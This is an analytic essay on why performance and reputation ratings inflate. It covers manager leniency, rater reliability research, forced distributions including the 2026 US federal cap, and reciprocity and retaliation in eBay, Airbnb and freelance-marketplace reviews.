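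Ratings depend a lot on whom the manager answers to. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), a Virginia Tech thesis, summarises work on accountability by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. People who knew the view of the person they would answer to shifted their decisions towards it, while those who didn't know it thought more carefully. Having to defend ratings to a director known to dislike complaints may therefore lead a manager to inflate them more. Managers also have to answer to the employee when they meet, and can usually guess what the employee would like to hear. By this reasoning, a company should ask managers to justify their ratings before they know what the reviewer thinks, and choose a reviewer who gains nothing from high ratings.

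### When inflation destroys information

Leniency alone need not mislead anyone, since a reader who knows how many points a manager adds can subtract them. If three employees deserve a 1, a 2 and a 3 and their manager adds two points to each rating, the recorded ratings are 3, 4 and 5. Even a reader who doesn't know about the added points can see who did best.

If two more employees deserve a 4 and a 5, the top three all receive the same rating, because the scale stops at 5. Even a reader who knows the manager well cannot tell them apart from their ratings. The last column of the table shows a different habit, in which the manager gives nobody less than a 3 but otherwise rates honestly.

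| Deserved rating | Manager adds 2 | Manager gives at least 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the first habit, a company can still identify its weakest employee, but to promote the best one it has to guess among three people. Under the second, it can identify the best employee but not the worst.

Information theory gives a way to measure the loss. Ratings carry −Σ p log₂ p bits of information per employee, where p is the share of employees who receive each rating. Honest ratings, with a fifth of employees at each level, carry 2.32 bits. Both distorted columns give one rating to three fifths of employees and two other ratings to a fifth each, so they carry 1.37 bits, a loss of about 41%. Yet the first habit raises the average rating by 1.4 points and the second by only 0.6, so a company that uses its average rating to measure inflation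 could easily miss the second habit.

Leniency does a different kind of damage when it varies between managers. If one manager is honest and another adds two points, an employee of the second who deserves a 2 will be rated above an employee of the first who deserves a 3. The leniency is noise in comparisons across the company. If it is normally distributed across managers with a standard deviation of one point, then, ignoring rounding and the limits of the scale, an employee who deserves one point more than someone in another team will still get the lower rating about 24% of the time. Averaging a manager's ratings over several years won't help, because the same leniency is in all of them.

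The company could subtract each manager's average rating before comparing people, but this assumes all teams are equally good. *Supervisors and performance systems*, which draws on records from a large Scandinavian service firm, points out that a better boss can raise the team's actual performance. Subtracting the average would penalise people for having a good manager.

If softening ratings for pay decisions destroys information, a test that predicts good work should agree less well with those ratings than with ratings made for research. Jawahar and Williams cite two relevant meta-analyses. As expected, job interview scores had an average correlation of 0.47 with research ratings and 0.36 with ratings made for pay and similar decisions. Scores on two mental ability tests showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.57 for research ratings and 0.83 for the others. The researchers attributed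 the second result to chance, since the 0.83 came from only ten studies totalling 581 people. The interview result is probably more reliable, but together the two are rather thin evidence.

### How much of a rating is the rater

If ratings mainly reflected the employee, two supervisors who rated the same person would mostly agree. In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt found an average correlation of 0.52 between supervisors' ratings of overall performance. Peers who rated the same employee agreed with one another less than supervisors did.

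If each supervisor's errors are independent, a correlation of 0.52 means that about half of the variation in one supervisor's ratings is error. An employee rated well above average is therefore probably only about half as far above average as their rating is. Averaging four supervisors' ratings would raise the reliable share to 81%, but few employees have four supervisors who know their work.

The correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees doesn't measure how lenient supervisors are in general. If both supervisors add a point to every rating, the correlation stays the same. But it can fall if they compress their ratings so that nearly everybody gets a 4 or a 5. Real differences between employees then show up less in the ratings, and the supervisors' quirks account for more of the remaining variation.

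Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, tried to separate the sources of variation in ratings, using two data sets of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Good performance is the most likely explanation when all seven ratings are high, but when one rater gives high marks for everything and the other six don't, the most likely explanation lies with that rater.

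The raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in the first set and 53% in the second, while the performance of the person rated accounted for only 21% and 25%. These ratings were for development and didn't affect pay, so a rating can reflect the rater more than the employee even when no money is at stake. The figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.52, because they cover separate aspects of performance and include ratings from peers and subordinates.

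Not all of the variation connected with raters should be counted as bias. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues analysed supervisors' ratings of two groups of 392 and 342 people. Differences connected with the rater made up the largest part of the variation, over 49%, while general performance made up over 27%. But one supervisor may see an employee with clients while another sees the same employee managing deliveries. If the employee is better at one than the other, the supervisors can disagree and both be right. Jackson and colleagues show that if even a moderate part of the variation connected with raters reflects real differences like these, ratings are considerably more reliable than the usual estimate implies. They also cite studies in which two raters watched the same person at the same time, where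 agreement was around 0.8.

Nobody has measured how much of the raters' share is softening. That share also includes differences in what raters saw, how high their standards were and how much they liked the person.

### The case for going easy

Managers who soften their judgements can reasonably argue that criticism is useless if the employee rejects it. In *Feedback Frequency and Appraisal Reactions*, Pichler, Beenen and Wood call acceptance of feedback a key precondition for improving. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi pooled 607 estimates of feedback's effect, from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 of a standard deviation, but in more than a third of cases it made performance worse.

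This is weaker support for softening than it seems, because Kluger and DeNisi report in a later article finding no evidence that news of failure and news of success differ in their average effect. On these averages, a manager who raises a 2 to a 3 to protect an employee's motivation has no reason to expect better work. Kluger and DeNisi theorize that feedback works less well the more it draws attention to the self and away from the task. If so, the manager should discuss the unfinished repairs and not the technician's character, whatever the rating.

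Bol offers better evidence for lenient rating. Employees whose managers compressed ratings improved less later, presumably because they had less to gain from doing well. But those with lenient managers performed better later, which Bol attributes to employees feeling fairly treated and working harder. The study wasn't an experiment, so other explanations are possible. For example, some managers who looked lenient may have noticed promise that the other measures missed and that the employees later fulfilled. Still, the result counts against the assumption that every inflated rating harms the firm.

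Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) describes a game-theory model by Iván Marinovic in which honest appraisals raise a firm's costs and reduce its profits, because they make employees' effort more volatile. *The role of performance appraisals in motivating employees* models workers who are unsure how well they are doing and how well their supervisor can judge it. Supervisors in this model give appraisals that are too positive on average, although both praise and criticism can demotivate. These models show that softening can be rational for a firm that cares mainly about motivation. A firm that also uses the ratings to choose whom to promote has to weigh the gain in motivation against worse promotion decisions.

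Acceptance also depends on who employees think the feedback comes from. People Managing People's *The Performance Feedback Paradox* describes research from 2021 in which AI-generated feedback improved employees' performance by 15%, but only if they didn't know where it came from. Employees who did know trusted it less and performed worse. Employees may similarly distrust an appraisal if they find out their manager used an AI model to draft it, however accurate the draft is. The research did not test whether such drafts are softer than what managers would write alone.

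### Gentle words and raised verdicts

Most arguments for leniency support gentle wording, and a manager can word an appraisal gently without raising the rating, just as a referee can be courteous without giving a higher score. The technician's manager could have said, "There were eleven unfinished jobs this year, which means a 2. Let's work out what went wrong."

Gentle wording can lead employees to think a judgement is more favourable than their manager meant. Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals*, ran six studies with 1,883 people and found that managers overestimate how accurately employees understand criticism. Schaerer and Swaab (2019), in *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?*, describe one of these studies, a survey of 173 managers and 566 employees at a multinational non-profit organisation. Employees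 reported how well they thought they had done in a recent appraisal, and managers predicted what the employees would say. Employees thought the feedback was more positive than their managers expected, and the gap grew as the feedback got worse.

Schaerer and colleagues traced the effect to the managers, who had expressed themselves too indirectly and made too little effort to consider how they would sound. They also tested for bias on the employees' side, such as wishful thinking, and found that it wasn't driving the effect. The managers knew what they meant and assumed that it came across. Vague phrases make this worse. Schaerer and Swaab note that people take "a real possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

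The gap was easy to close in role-plays. In one, 117 MBA students gave appraisals to people recruited online, and the gap disappeared among students who had been warned beforehand that employees would probably see the evaluation differently. In another, it disappeared when employees asked for feedback that was as accurate as possible. A $10 bonus for managers whose employees could correctly estimate their own rating also made the feedback more accurate. But the managers in these role-plays had no team bonuses to protect and would not be working with the employee the next day. A warning will probably help less when managers are vague on purpose than when they are vague by accident.

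Schaerer and Swaab also advise managers to ask employees to repeat the feedback in their own words. After the meeting, a company could ask employees what rating they think they received and compare their answers with its records. This would show that the technician had heard nearly a 4 when the manager wrote down a 3, but not that the manager had believed the right rating was a 2.

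## Caps, forced distributions and the abolition of ratings

When managers rate nearly everyone a 4 or a 5, an employer can impose a *forced distribution*, a rule that fixes or caps the share of people who may receive each rating. Jack Welch, a former head of General Electric, made famous a version that sorted staff into a top 20%, a middle 70% and a bottom 10%. Other employers cap only the highest ratings. A few have stopped giving ratings.

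### What a cap can and cannot restore

A cap on high ratings counters the motives that lead managers to rate too generously. A manager who can give a 4 or a 5 to only four people on a team of ten can't please everyone, so being generous to one person means denying a high rating to another. The cap also gives the manager an excuse in an awkward meeting. But it limits only how many people get high ratings. It doesn't help the manager choose the right people, and the right number differs from team to team.

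Suppose two teams have ten people each, and 40% may receive a 4 or a 5. Suppose also that the managers know exactly who deserves one and are as honest as the rule allows. The table shows how many of the 20 people are wrongly given or denied a 4 or a 5.

| Who deserves a 4 or 5 | Exactly 40% of each team | At most 40% of each team | At most 40% of both teams together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight in team A, none in team B | 8 | 4 | 0 |
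| Eight in each team | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Nobody | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, a fixed share takes high ratings from four people in team A who earned them and gives four to people in team B who didn't. Pooling the teams solves this, but only because the total number of people who earned high ratings happens to match the quota. When both teams are strong, every version of the rule denies eight people high ratings they earned. When both are weak, a cap does no harm, but it wouldn't stop a lenient manager from giving a 4 to four people who didn't earn it.

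This matters even for ordinary teams. If 40% of all staff deserve a high rating and chance alone decides who works where, only about 25% of ten-person teams will contain exactly four such people, and about 37% will contain more.

Pooling also requires somebody to compare people across teams. If team B's manager is lenient and proposes eight people too, that person must choose eight from sixteen. If they have no independent knowledge of the work, the obvious compromise is to take four from each team, which has the same effect as the per-team rule.

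Even when a cap on high ratings is the right size, raters will misplace some employees. In the appraisal research discussed earlier, two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlated at only about 0.52. If the disagreement is all random error, and both performance and error are normally distributed, about 71% of the people one supervisor places in the top 40% belong there. Among 1,000 employees, roughly 118 of the 400 high ratings would go to the wrong people.

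### The US federal cap

The United States government adopted a cap in 2026. Most federal agencies rate staff from 1 to 5, where 3 means "fully successful". In February, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules across the government, published its case for change in *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026). OPM reported that about 64.4% of staff on the five-level scale received a 4 or a 5 in the fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and 0.5% received less than a 3. In 2013, about 61% of staff already had one of the top two ratings.

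Federal rules had long banned forced distributions for these employees. OPM proposed lifting the ban once before but dropped the idea in 1995, when critics persuaded it that forced distributions were "incompatible with effective performance management". It now argues that the law requires agencies to evaluate performance accurately, and that a system can't be accurate if it gives close to half of employees the highest rating. It also says managers inflate ratings to avoid giving criticism or facing the arbitration that staff could demand through their unions. In a 2024 survey, only 47% of federal employees agreed that their unit recognised differences in performance in a meaningful way.

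The survey is the stronger evidence here because it comes from people who see the work. OPM also contrasts the 88% of employees who think their unit usually meets its customers' needs with the public's low trust in government. That contrast is weak evidence about ratings, because people can distrust a government for reasons unrelated to how well its staff process forms.

Opposition began inside the government. Government Executive's *OPM formally proposes limiting top performance ratings for federal workers* (2026) reported that almost all agency officials who commented on a December draft criticized it, and that OPM then proposed it mostly unchanged. *Trump admin plans to limit high marks for feds* (Bogardus, 2026) reported outside critics' warnings that more staff would end up on improvement plans or lose their jobs.

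OPM's director, Scott Kupor, announced the final rule on 24 July. In *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate* (2026), he told agencies that from 6 August OPM could require and enforce a distribution of ratings, and that staff could no longer challenge ratings through grievance procedures. The rule covers only the top two levels and sets no percentage, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*. OPM set the cap at 40% in September, near the end of the year under appraisal. Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026) reported that OPM called it "a ceiling, not a target".

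According to a message sent to NASA staff on 5 October and reproduced in Cowing's *NASA FY26 Performance Expectations and Standards* (2026), no more than 40% of employees may receive a rating of 4 or 5 for fiscal 2026. Agencies calculate the share separately for executives and other staff. The limit for executives is looser than the 30% that OPM's *Issuance of Regulations on Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025) had set for career senior executives.

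*Changes to Performance Management*, an OPM briefing for employees, explains the procedure. A supervisor gives each employee a preliminary rating without regard to the cap, then ranks the group. A panel of senior staff compares the groups and assigns final ratings that fit the cap, and the supervisor tells the employee the result. OPM denies that this will set colleagues against one another, arguing that agencies will apply the cap to large groups. OPM's *Performance Management Officer Manual* (2026) lets offices within an agency have different shares of high ratings as long as the agency as a whole complies.

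This avoids the worst of the two-team problem in principle, but the result depends on the panel, which has to judge, for example, whether an accountant's good year was better than an engineer's. Supervisors who expect the panel to cut their ratings also have a reason to propose higher ones. And a supervisor who proposed a 4 may have to give the employee a 3 without being able to explain the difference.

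OPM expected the cap to help agencies identify poor performers as well as excellent ones, but a cap on the top two levels is badly suited to identifying poor performers, because most of the people it moves down get a 3. In fiscal 2024, 42.7% of staff on the five-level scale received a 5 and 21.7% a 4. If the rest followed the three-year pattern, ratings carried about 1.58 bits of information per employee, by the measure used earlier. With 40% in the top two levels, split evenly, and the same 0.5% below a 3, they would carry about 1.42 bits. A high rating would mean more because fewer people would have one, but about 60% of staff would get a 3, including most of the weak ones. OPM is also abolishing the 2 from fiscal 2027. Few managers used it, but a manager who thinks an employee falls short and is unwilling to give a 1 will then have to give a 3.

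### Early results and complaints

Ratings at OPM started to fall before any cap took effect. *(Not) Managing Performance* (Kupor, 2025) reports that the share of OPM staff who received a 4 or a 5 fell from 81.7% in fiscal 2024 to 70.9% in fiscal 2025. Among its most senior executives, who knew that a cap was coming the next year, the share fell from 94.7% to 51.5%. The executives' percentages could come from groups as small as 19 people in the first year and 33 in the second, so a few individuals could have made much of the difference.

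Raters gave fewer high marks after their superiors asked for fewer. Kupor calls the change an improvement, but the figures can't show whether the executives who dropped to a 3 were the weaker ones. An agency that judges its appraisals by the shape of the distribution is using that shape as another proxy.

By October the complaints were public. *‘A rushed and complicated system.’* (Heckman, 2026) reported that staff felt in the dark about the limits, that managers were "playing a numbers game", and that the mandate risked pitting teammates against each other. A week later, *IRS says it needs top performers* (Heckman, 2026) described a division of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, that had reassigned employees to clear backlogs. The division warned staff who might get lower ratings this year not to respond by "deliberately choosing mediocrity". The warning suggests that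 managers thought some staff might do so, though it isn't evidence that anyone did.

In the most serious claim, a whistleblower alleged that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) pushed its 2025 ratings artificially low by imposing a forced distribution months before the government lifted its ban on the practice (Wagner, 2026, *‘It’s The Price is Right’*). If the allegation is true, USCIS broke the rule then in force. Showing that the lower ratings were also less accurate would require comparing them with the supervisors' original judgements and with the work itself.

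### Experiments

Federal agencies changed their rules, staffing and bonuses at about the same time, so even good data from them will be hard to interpret. Laboratory experiments can avoid this problem by changing only the rating rule.

In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013) put participants into groups of one supervisor and three workers. The workers did a tedious counting task, and each earned a bonus that depended on the supervisor's rating. Some supervisors could rate as they pleased, while others had to give one high, one middling and one low grade. Workers produced about 6% to 12% more under the forced distribution. A likely reason is that lenient supervisors gave decent ratings to almost everyone, so workers had little to gain by working harder.

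The benefit was less clear, however, among participants who had already worked under free ratings, as all existing employees have when a company introduces a cap. And when the experimenters gave workers a simple way to sabotage one another, the forced distribution did harm. If only one of three people can get a high grade, a colleague's success may cost you your bonus, which it wouldn't under free ratings.

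OPM correctly cites an earlier version of this experiment as evidence that forced distributions counter leniency. The sabotage result is a reason for OPM to keep its promise about large groups, because someone competing with 5,000 others gains almost nothing by hindering the person at the next desk. But if a panel asks each office for its best two candidates, colleagues in the same office become direct rivals again.

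Colleagues can also do damage through their assessments of one another. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm paid students to prepare letters and envelopes, either by the piece or with an extra prize for the best worker. In some sessions the students assessed one another's output, and those assessments affected pay. The prize raised effort only when peer assessments did not affect pay. When they did, students competing for the prize marked one another down more, and they worked less because they expected the same treatment. An employer who caps ratings and also collects peer feedback should expect some of the same harsher marking and reduced effort.

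A prize for one winner is harsher than a 40% cap, and students in a laboratory don't have to keep working together. Workplace research is more mixed. A 2024 review by Wijayanti and colleagues, summarised by OPM, covered 41 articles on forced distributions. Several found that forced distributions made ratings more accurate by reducing leniency. Others found discrimination, a sense of unfairness, and less willingness to help colleagues or share knowledge. The reviewers still concluded that a carefully run system can raise satisfaction and reduce turnover.

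### Keeping or dropping ratings

An employer might do better without ratings if managers inflate them when unconstrained and misplace people under caps or forced distributions. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler et al., 2016) presents the arguments for and against abolishing ratings, and grew out of a debate among industrial psychologists at a conference the year before.

The best argument for dropping ratings is that psychologists spent decades redesigning scales and training raters, with disappointing results, and raters still disagree about the same employee. Employers also want one number to serve conflicting purposes. An employee who wants a raise has reason to hide the weaknesses that a useful conversation about development would have to cover.

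Defenders of ratings reply that employers will judge people even without them, because somebody still has to decide who gets the promotion and the larger raise. Without a recorded rating, managers make that decision from impressions that the employee can't see and nobody can audit. They also argue that the difficulty of measuring performance well doesn't excuse an employer from trying.

The second argument seems stronger where pay and promotion depend on individual judgement. Unreliable ratings are a good reason to give them less weight or to average more of them, but without ratings a manager would rely on an opinion that has the same faults and leaves no record. The case for abolition is stronger where an employer pays everyone in a job the same and wants appraisals only to help people improve.

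What companies did next partly supports this. The consulting firm Deloitte replaced its annual rating with a new kind of rating, in which team leaders answer four short questions about each person after a project, such as whether they would always want that person on their team. The software company Adobe went further in 2012, replacing annual reviews with regular conversations, and reported that far fewer people resigned afterwards. However, this is the company's own before-and-after comparison, and resignations can fall for many reasons.

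CEB, a research and advisory firm, reported less favourable results in 2016, when it compared employees at companies with and without ratings. At companies that had removed ratings, employees rated the quality of their conversations with managers about 14% lower, and managers spent less time on informal feedback even though they had less paperwork. Performance was about 10% lower. Companies that abolish ratings may have had worse problems to begin with, so the comparison can't prove that abolition caused the differences. But it is evidence against the hope that managers will talk more frankly without ratings.

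An employer can also keep ratings but stop basing bonuses on them. Cowing reproduces NASA's plan to spend its whole awards budget for ordinary staff on awards for particular achievements during the year. Federal News Network, by contrast, reported that OPM expected a smaller group of high performers to mean bigger bonuses for those at the top. This would make each high rating more valuable and give managers more reason to fight for one. NASA's plan should ease that pressure, though supervisors can still be generous with the awards.

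## Withheld criticism when the person judged can answer back

An employer can cap the ratings its managers give, but an online marketplace has much less power over its customers, who usually judge one seller at a time and needn't write a review at all. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) point out in *Reputation Inflation* that a grading curve is hard to impose on buyers like these. On many sites the seller also rates the buyer, so a buyer who complains may soon get a bad rating in return. Students and teachers judge each other too, as do referees and authors when a conference asks authors to rate their reviews.

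### Who stays silent

Suppose 100 customers buy from a shop. Seventy are satisfied and would give it 5 stars, and thirty are dissatisfied and would give it 2. If they all wrote reviews, the average would be 4.10. If instead 60% of the satisfied customers write one but only 20% of the dissatisfied customers do, perhaps because the rest of the dissatisfied customers expect an argument, the shop gets 42 fives and 6 twos, an average of 4.63. The average is about half a star too high even though every review is honest.

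If the shop starts quarrelling with people who complain, even fewer of them will review it. The table shows what happens when their review rate falls to 10%, and adds a worse shop that is better at silencing complaints.

| Shop | Satisfied and dissatisfied customers | Share of each who review | Average if everyone reviewed | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | 70 and 30 | 60% and 20% | 4.10 | 4.63 |
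| First shop, after it starts quarrelling | 70 and 30 | 60% and 10% | 4.10 | 4.80 |
| Worse shop | 60 and 40 | 60% and 5% | 3.80 | 4.84 |

The ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied reviewers is the ratio among all customers multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' reviewing rates. For the first shop this is 70/30 × 60/20, or 7 to 1. A marketplace that knew the reviewing rates could work out the ratio among all customers from the reviews. In practice it can see that 52 customers wrote nothing, but it can't tell that 24 of them were unhappy.

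*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) cites an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that eBay buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. In the paper's own US and German samples, less than 2% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. The 21% depends on assumptions about why people leave no rating, but even half that figure would mean that most dissatisfaction went unreported.

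Paying silent customers to write reviews gives a more direct test. *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021) describes an experiment that Airbnb, the short-term rental site, ran from 2014 to 2016 on listings with no reviews. Airbnb offered a coupon, worth $25 according to *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020), to some guests who had gone many days without reviewing their stay. The offer raised review rates by more than half, and the share of five-star reviews was eight percentage points lower. So guests who would otherwise have stayed silent were less happy than those who reviewed unprompted.

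But the extra reviews did little for the market. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, found that the listings sold as many nights as before and that measures of the quality of later stays didn't improve. Perhaps one extra review matters little to a listing that will soon get others anyway.

### Retaliation on eBay

Until spring 2007, eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. eBay published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first. Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. About 70% of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have done so in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%.

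Sellers' ratings also depended heavily on what buyers had given them. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second, compared with 0.35 when the buyer did. Bad transactions that annoy both sides would produce some correlation in either order, but they don't explain such a large difference. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer had just given them one, and after about three days if the buyer's rating was positive.

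A retaliatory rating could harm a buyer because about 65% of traders both bought and sold, and eBay combined the ratings from both roles in one score. Retaliating could also help the seller remove the original complaint, because traders could withdraw a pair of ratings by mutual agreement, and a buyer who had just received a negative rating had a reason to agree.

Retaliation accounted for less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left ratings, but it could still do harm, because buyers who feared it could say nothing or wait for the seller to rate first. Reciprocity also helped get many satisfactory transactions on record, because sellers often promised a positive rating in return for one. A site that prevented retaliation by removing every opportunity for reciprocity might therefore lose honest praise too.

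### Two remedies in the laboratory

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on two possible changes. The first was to hide both ratings until both sides had rated or the deadline had passed. The second was to keep the old ratings and add a detailed rating that only buyers could give and that sellers couldn't answer.

They compared both with the old system in a laboratory market of 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a seller's product, and the seller chose its quality after the auction. Buyers paid automatically and couldn't cheat, so a seller had no legitimate reason to rate a buyer negatively. There was a small fee for leaving a rating.

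| | Old system | Hidden ratings | Added detailed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Increase in value created by trade | – | 16% | 27% |

Under both new systems, buyers were harsher about mediocre products, and a good score became a better sign of a good seller. Only the 27% increase was statistically significant. The experiment may also overstate the benefits of hidden ratings, because a dishonest seller on a real site could keep a complaint from being published until the deadline and cheat other buyers in the meantime.

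Evidence from real sites is broadly consistent with these results. The freelance programming site RentACoder began hiding ratings in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Programmers received fewer ratings, but average scores didn't change significantly. On MercadoLivre, a Brazilian site that hid ratings, about 19% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn, though Brazilian sellers or postal services may have given buyers more to complain about.

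In 2007 eBay added detailed ratings, which let buyers score sellers from 1 to 5 on four points, such as the accuracy of the description. eBay showed only the averages, and only once a seller had at least ten ratings. Buyers soon used the new ratings to criticize sellers anonymously. About 15% of those who gave the lowest detailed rating still rated the seller positive in the old system, where the seller could see their rating.

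Keeping criticism out of the open rating protected buyers well from retaliation. When a buyer gave the lowest detailed rating, the chance of a negative rating from the seller was 46.8% if the buyer's open rating was also negative, and 0.4% if it was positive. Suppose a buyer values warning others at 1 unit. At the first rate, the buyer will keep quiet if retaliation would do more than about 2.1 units of harm (1 divided by 0.468). At the second rate, the harm would have to exceed 250 units. The comparison is imperfect because buyers who complained openly may have had worse disputes.

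eBay later stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Filippas and colleagues cite Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, who found that ratings became more informative and buyers more satisfied after sellers could no longer retaliate.

### Simultaneous reviews on Airbnb

Airbnb tested hidden reviews in May and June 2014. For some hosts, it kept publishing each review immediately. For others, it hid reviews until both guest and host had written one or 14 days had passed since checkout. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, report that with hidden reviews, the share of guests' ratings with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of guests' reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%.

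Those changes are small, though they look larger in relative terms. According to Holtz and Fradkin, negative text became 12% more common in guests' reviews and 17% more common in hosts'. One-star ratings from guests became 31% less common, because some had been revenge for a bad review from the host. Hiding reviews therefore removed unfair criticism and encouraged fair criticism. After Airbnb extended the system to the whole site in July, three- and four-star ratings became more common.

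Unlike in the laboratory, people reviewed more often. Hosts wrote about 10% more reviews and guests about 2% more, probably because they had to submit a review before they could read the other side's. Among people who hadn't reviewed first, the chance of reviewing within a day of the other side's review rose by 39% for guests and 74% for hosts.

However, Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in *adverse selection*, the problem of poor hosts or guests staying in the market because others can't tell them from good ones. Preventing retaliation made reviews a little more honest but didn't visibly help people choose. Almost three-quarters of guests still gave five stars when the host couldn't respond to their rating, so either most stays were excellent or guests had other reasons to be generous.

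### Scores that rise for years

Filippas and colleagues studied how such generosity can grow over time, using data from a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. Holtz and Fradkin identify the market as Upwork. Employers rate workers from 1 to 5 on six aspects of the job, including skills and communication. The site hides ratings as Airbnb does, so neither side can retaliate in its own rating.

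The average score nevertheless rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. Scores also rose in the four other marketplaces for which Filippas and colleagues got data: a competing labour market, a home-sharing site, a site for renting out a durable asset, and a local services site.

Rising scores could mean that workers were getting better or that employers were lowering their standards. To separate the two, Filippas and colleagues looked at private feedback, which the site collected from employers for a time and promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15% said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, but fewer than 4% gave a public score of 3 or less. Of those who said "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave 4 stars or more. Employers who were privately happy almost never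 gave bad public scores.

From June 2014 to February 2015, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly, widening the gap between them by 3.5 percentage points. If public scores had risen because employers were happier, private scores should have risen too.

The private scores cover less than a year, so Filippas and colleagues used written comments to study the whole period. They trained a program on early reviews to predict an employer's score from the comment, then applied it to later reviews. Between 2006 and 2016, the average score rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the average predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. By this measure, about 68% of the rise (0.61 of 0.90 points) came from lower standards.

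The true share may be higher, because written praise can inflate too. One employer called a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development!" But if employers had moved criticism from their scores to their comments, the method would overstate the inflation. A simpler check is to compare the scores given alongside the same word. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

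### Why scores keep rising

Reluctance to hurt a worker can explain why scores are high, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues argue that a given score harms a worker more as other scores rise. A 4 is respectable when the average is 3.74, but suggests that something went wrong when the average is 4.85. An employer who doesn't want to harm the worker then gives a 5, which raises the average again.

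Their formal model works differently. Workers are either good or poor, jobs go well or badly, and ratings are either good or bad. An employer whose job went badly gains b from reporting it honestly but also loses cΔw, where Δw is the pay a worker loses by getting a bad rating instead of a good one, and c is how much of that loss the employer feels. The employer gives a good rating anyway if b ≤ cΔw. If p is the share of employers who report bad jobs honestly, then

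Δw = θ(1 − θ)(g − h)² / (k − pk²).

Here θ is the share of good workers, g is the chance that a good worker does a job well, h is that chance for a poor worker, and k is the overall chance that a job goes badly.

Suppose half the workers are good, g is 0.8 and h is 0.2, so that k is 0.5. Suppose also that b is 0.09 and employers' values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every employer is honest, a worker loses 0.36 from a bad rating, where 1 is the value of a successful job. Any employer whose c is at least 0.25 will then start giving good ratings to bad work. This makes good ratings less impressive, so workers lose less from a bad one and employers become less reluctant to be honest. The market settles where 40% of employers are honest about bad jobs and a worker loses 0.225 from a bad rating. At that point 80% of ratings are good, although only half the jobs went well.

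In this version of the model, then, a bad rating becomes less damaging as inflation spreads, while a 4-star score becomes more damaging. With only two ratings, a bad one always means that the job went badly, so the model can't show how a respectable score becomes an insult. It does show why ratings can settle at an inflated level even though employers benefit from honesty. The argument that inflation causes more inflation is plausible, but it needs a scale with more than two points.

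In March 2015, the site began to show each worker's average private score to other employers, updating it only after every five new ratings so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. If employers had feared only retaliation, their private scores shouldn't have changed. But these scores started to rise immediately, while the scores predicted from written comments did not. Over the following months, the gap between the two averaged 0.13 points on a ten-point scale.

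The effect is small, but it suggests that employers softened their ratings out of concern for workers' prospects, as the anonymous supervisors did in Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment. Fear may still play a part, because a worker can complain or refuse future jobs. In surveys described in the 2019 version of Filippas and colleagues' paper, some employers said they feared retaliation and others said they didn't want to harm the worker. Workers may also have started asking for high private scores once those scores mattered.

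Ratings of products and large businesses tend to be more varied, and average ratings on Amazon have sometimes fallen over time. This fits the explanation, because few people worry that a bad product review will hurt someone's career.

### Who gains from higher ratings

A marketplace could try to reverse the inflation, but it may not want to. In *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, Aziz, Li and Telang studied a food-delivery company in a large Asian city that changed how it displayed ratings in one neighbourhood. The change raised the displayed ratings of the neighbourhood's 48 restaurants and made them more alike, so the researchers could see how customers respond to inflated ratings when the food hasn't improved.

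*Inflation of online ratings can be beneficial and detrimental* (2022) reports that over 13 weeks in mid-2017, customers bought more when ratings were inflated. But they tried fewer new restaurants, and sales became more concentrated among popular ones. When ratings no longer distinguished restaurants well, people relied more on what they already knew. The study doesn't cover long-term effects, so customers may eventually have learned to distrust the ratings. In the short run, the company had a good commercial reason to keep ratings high.

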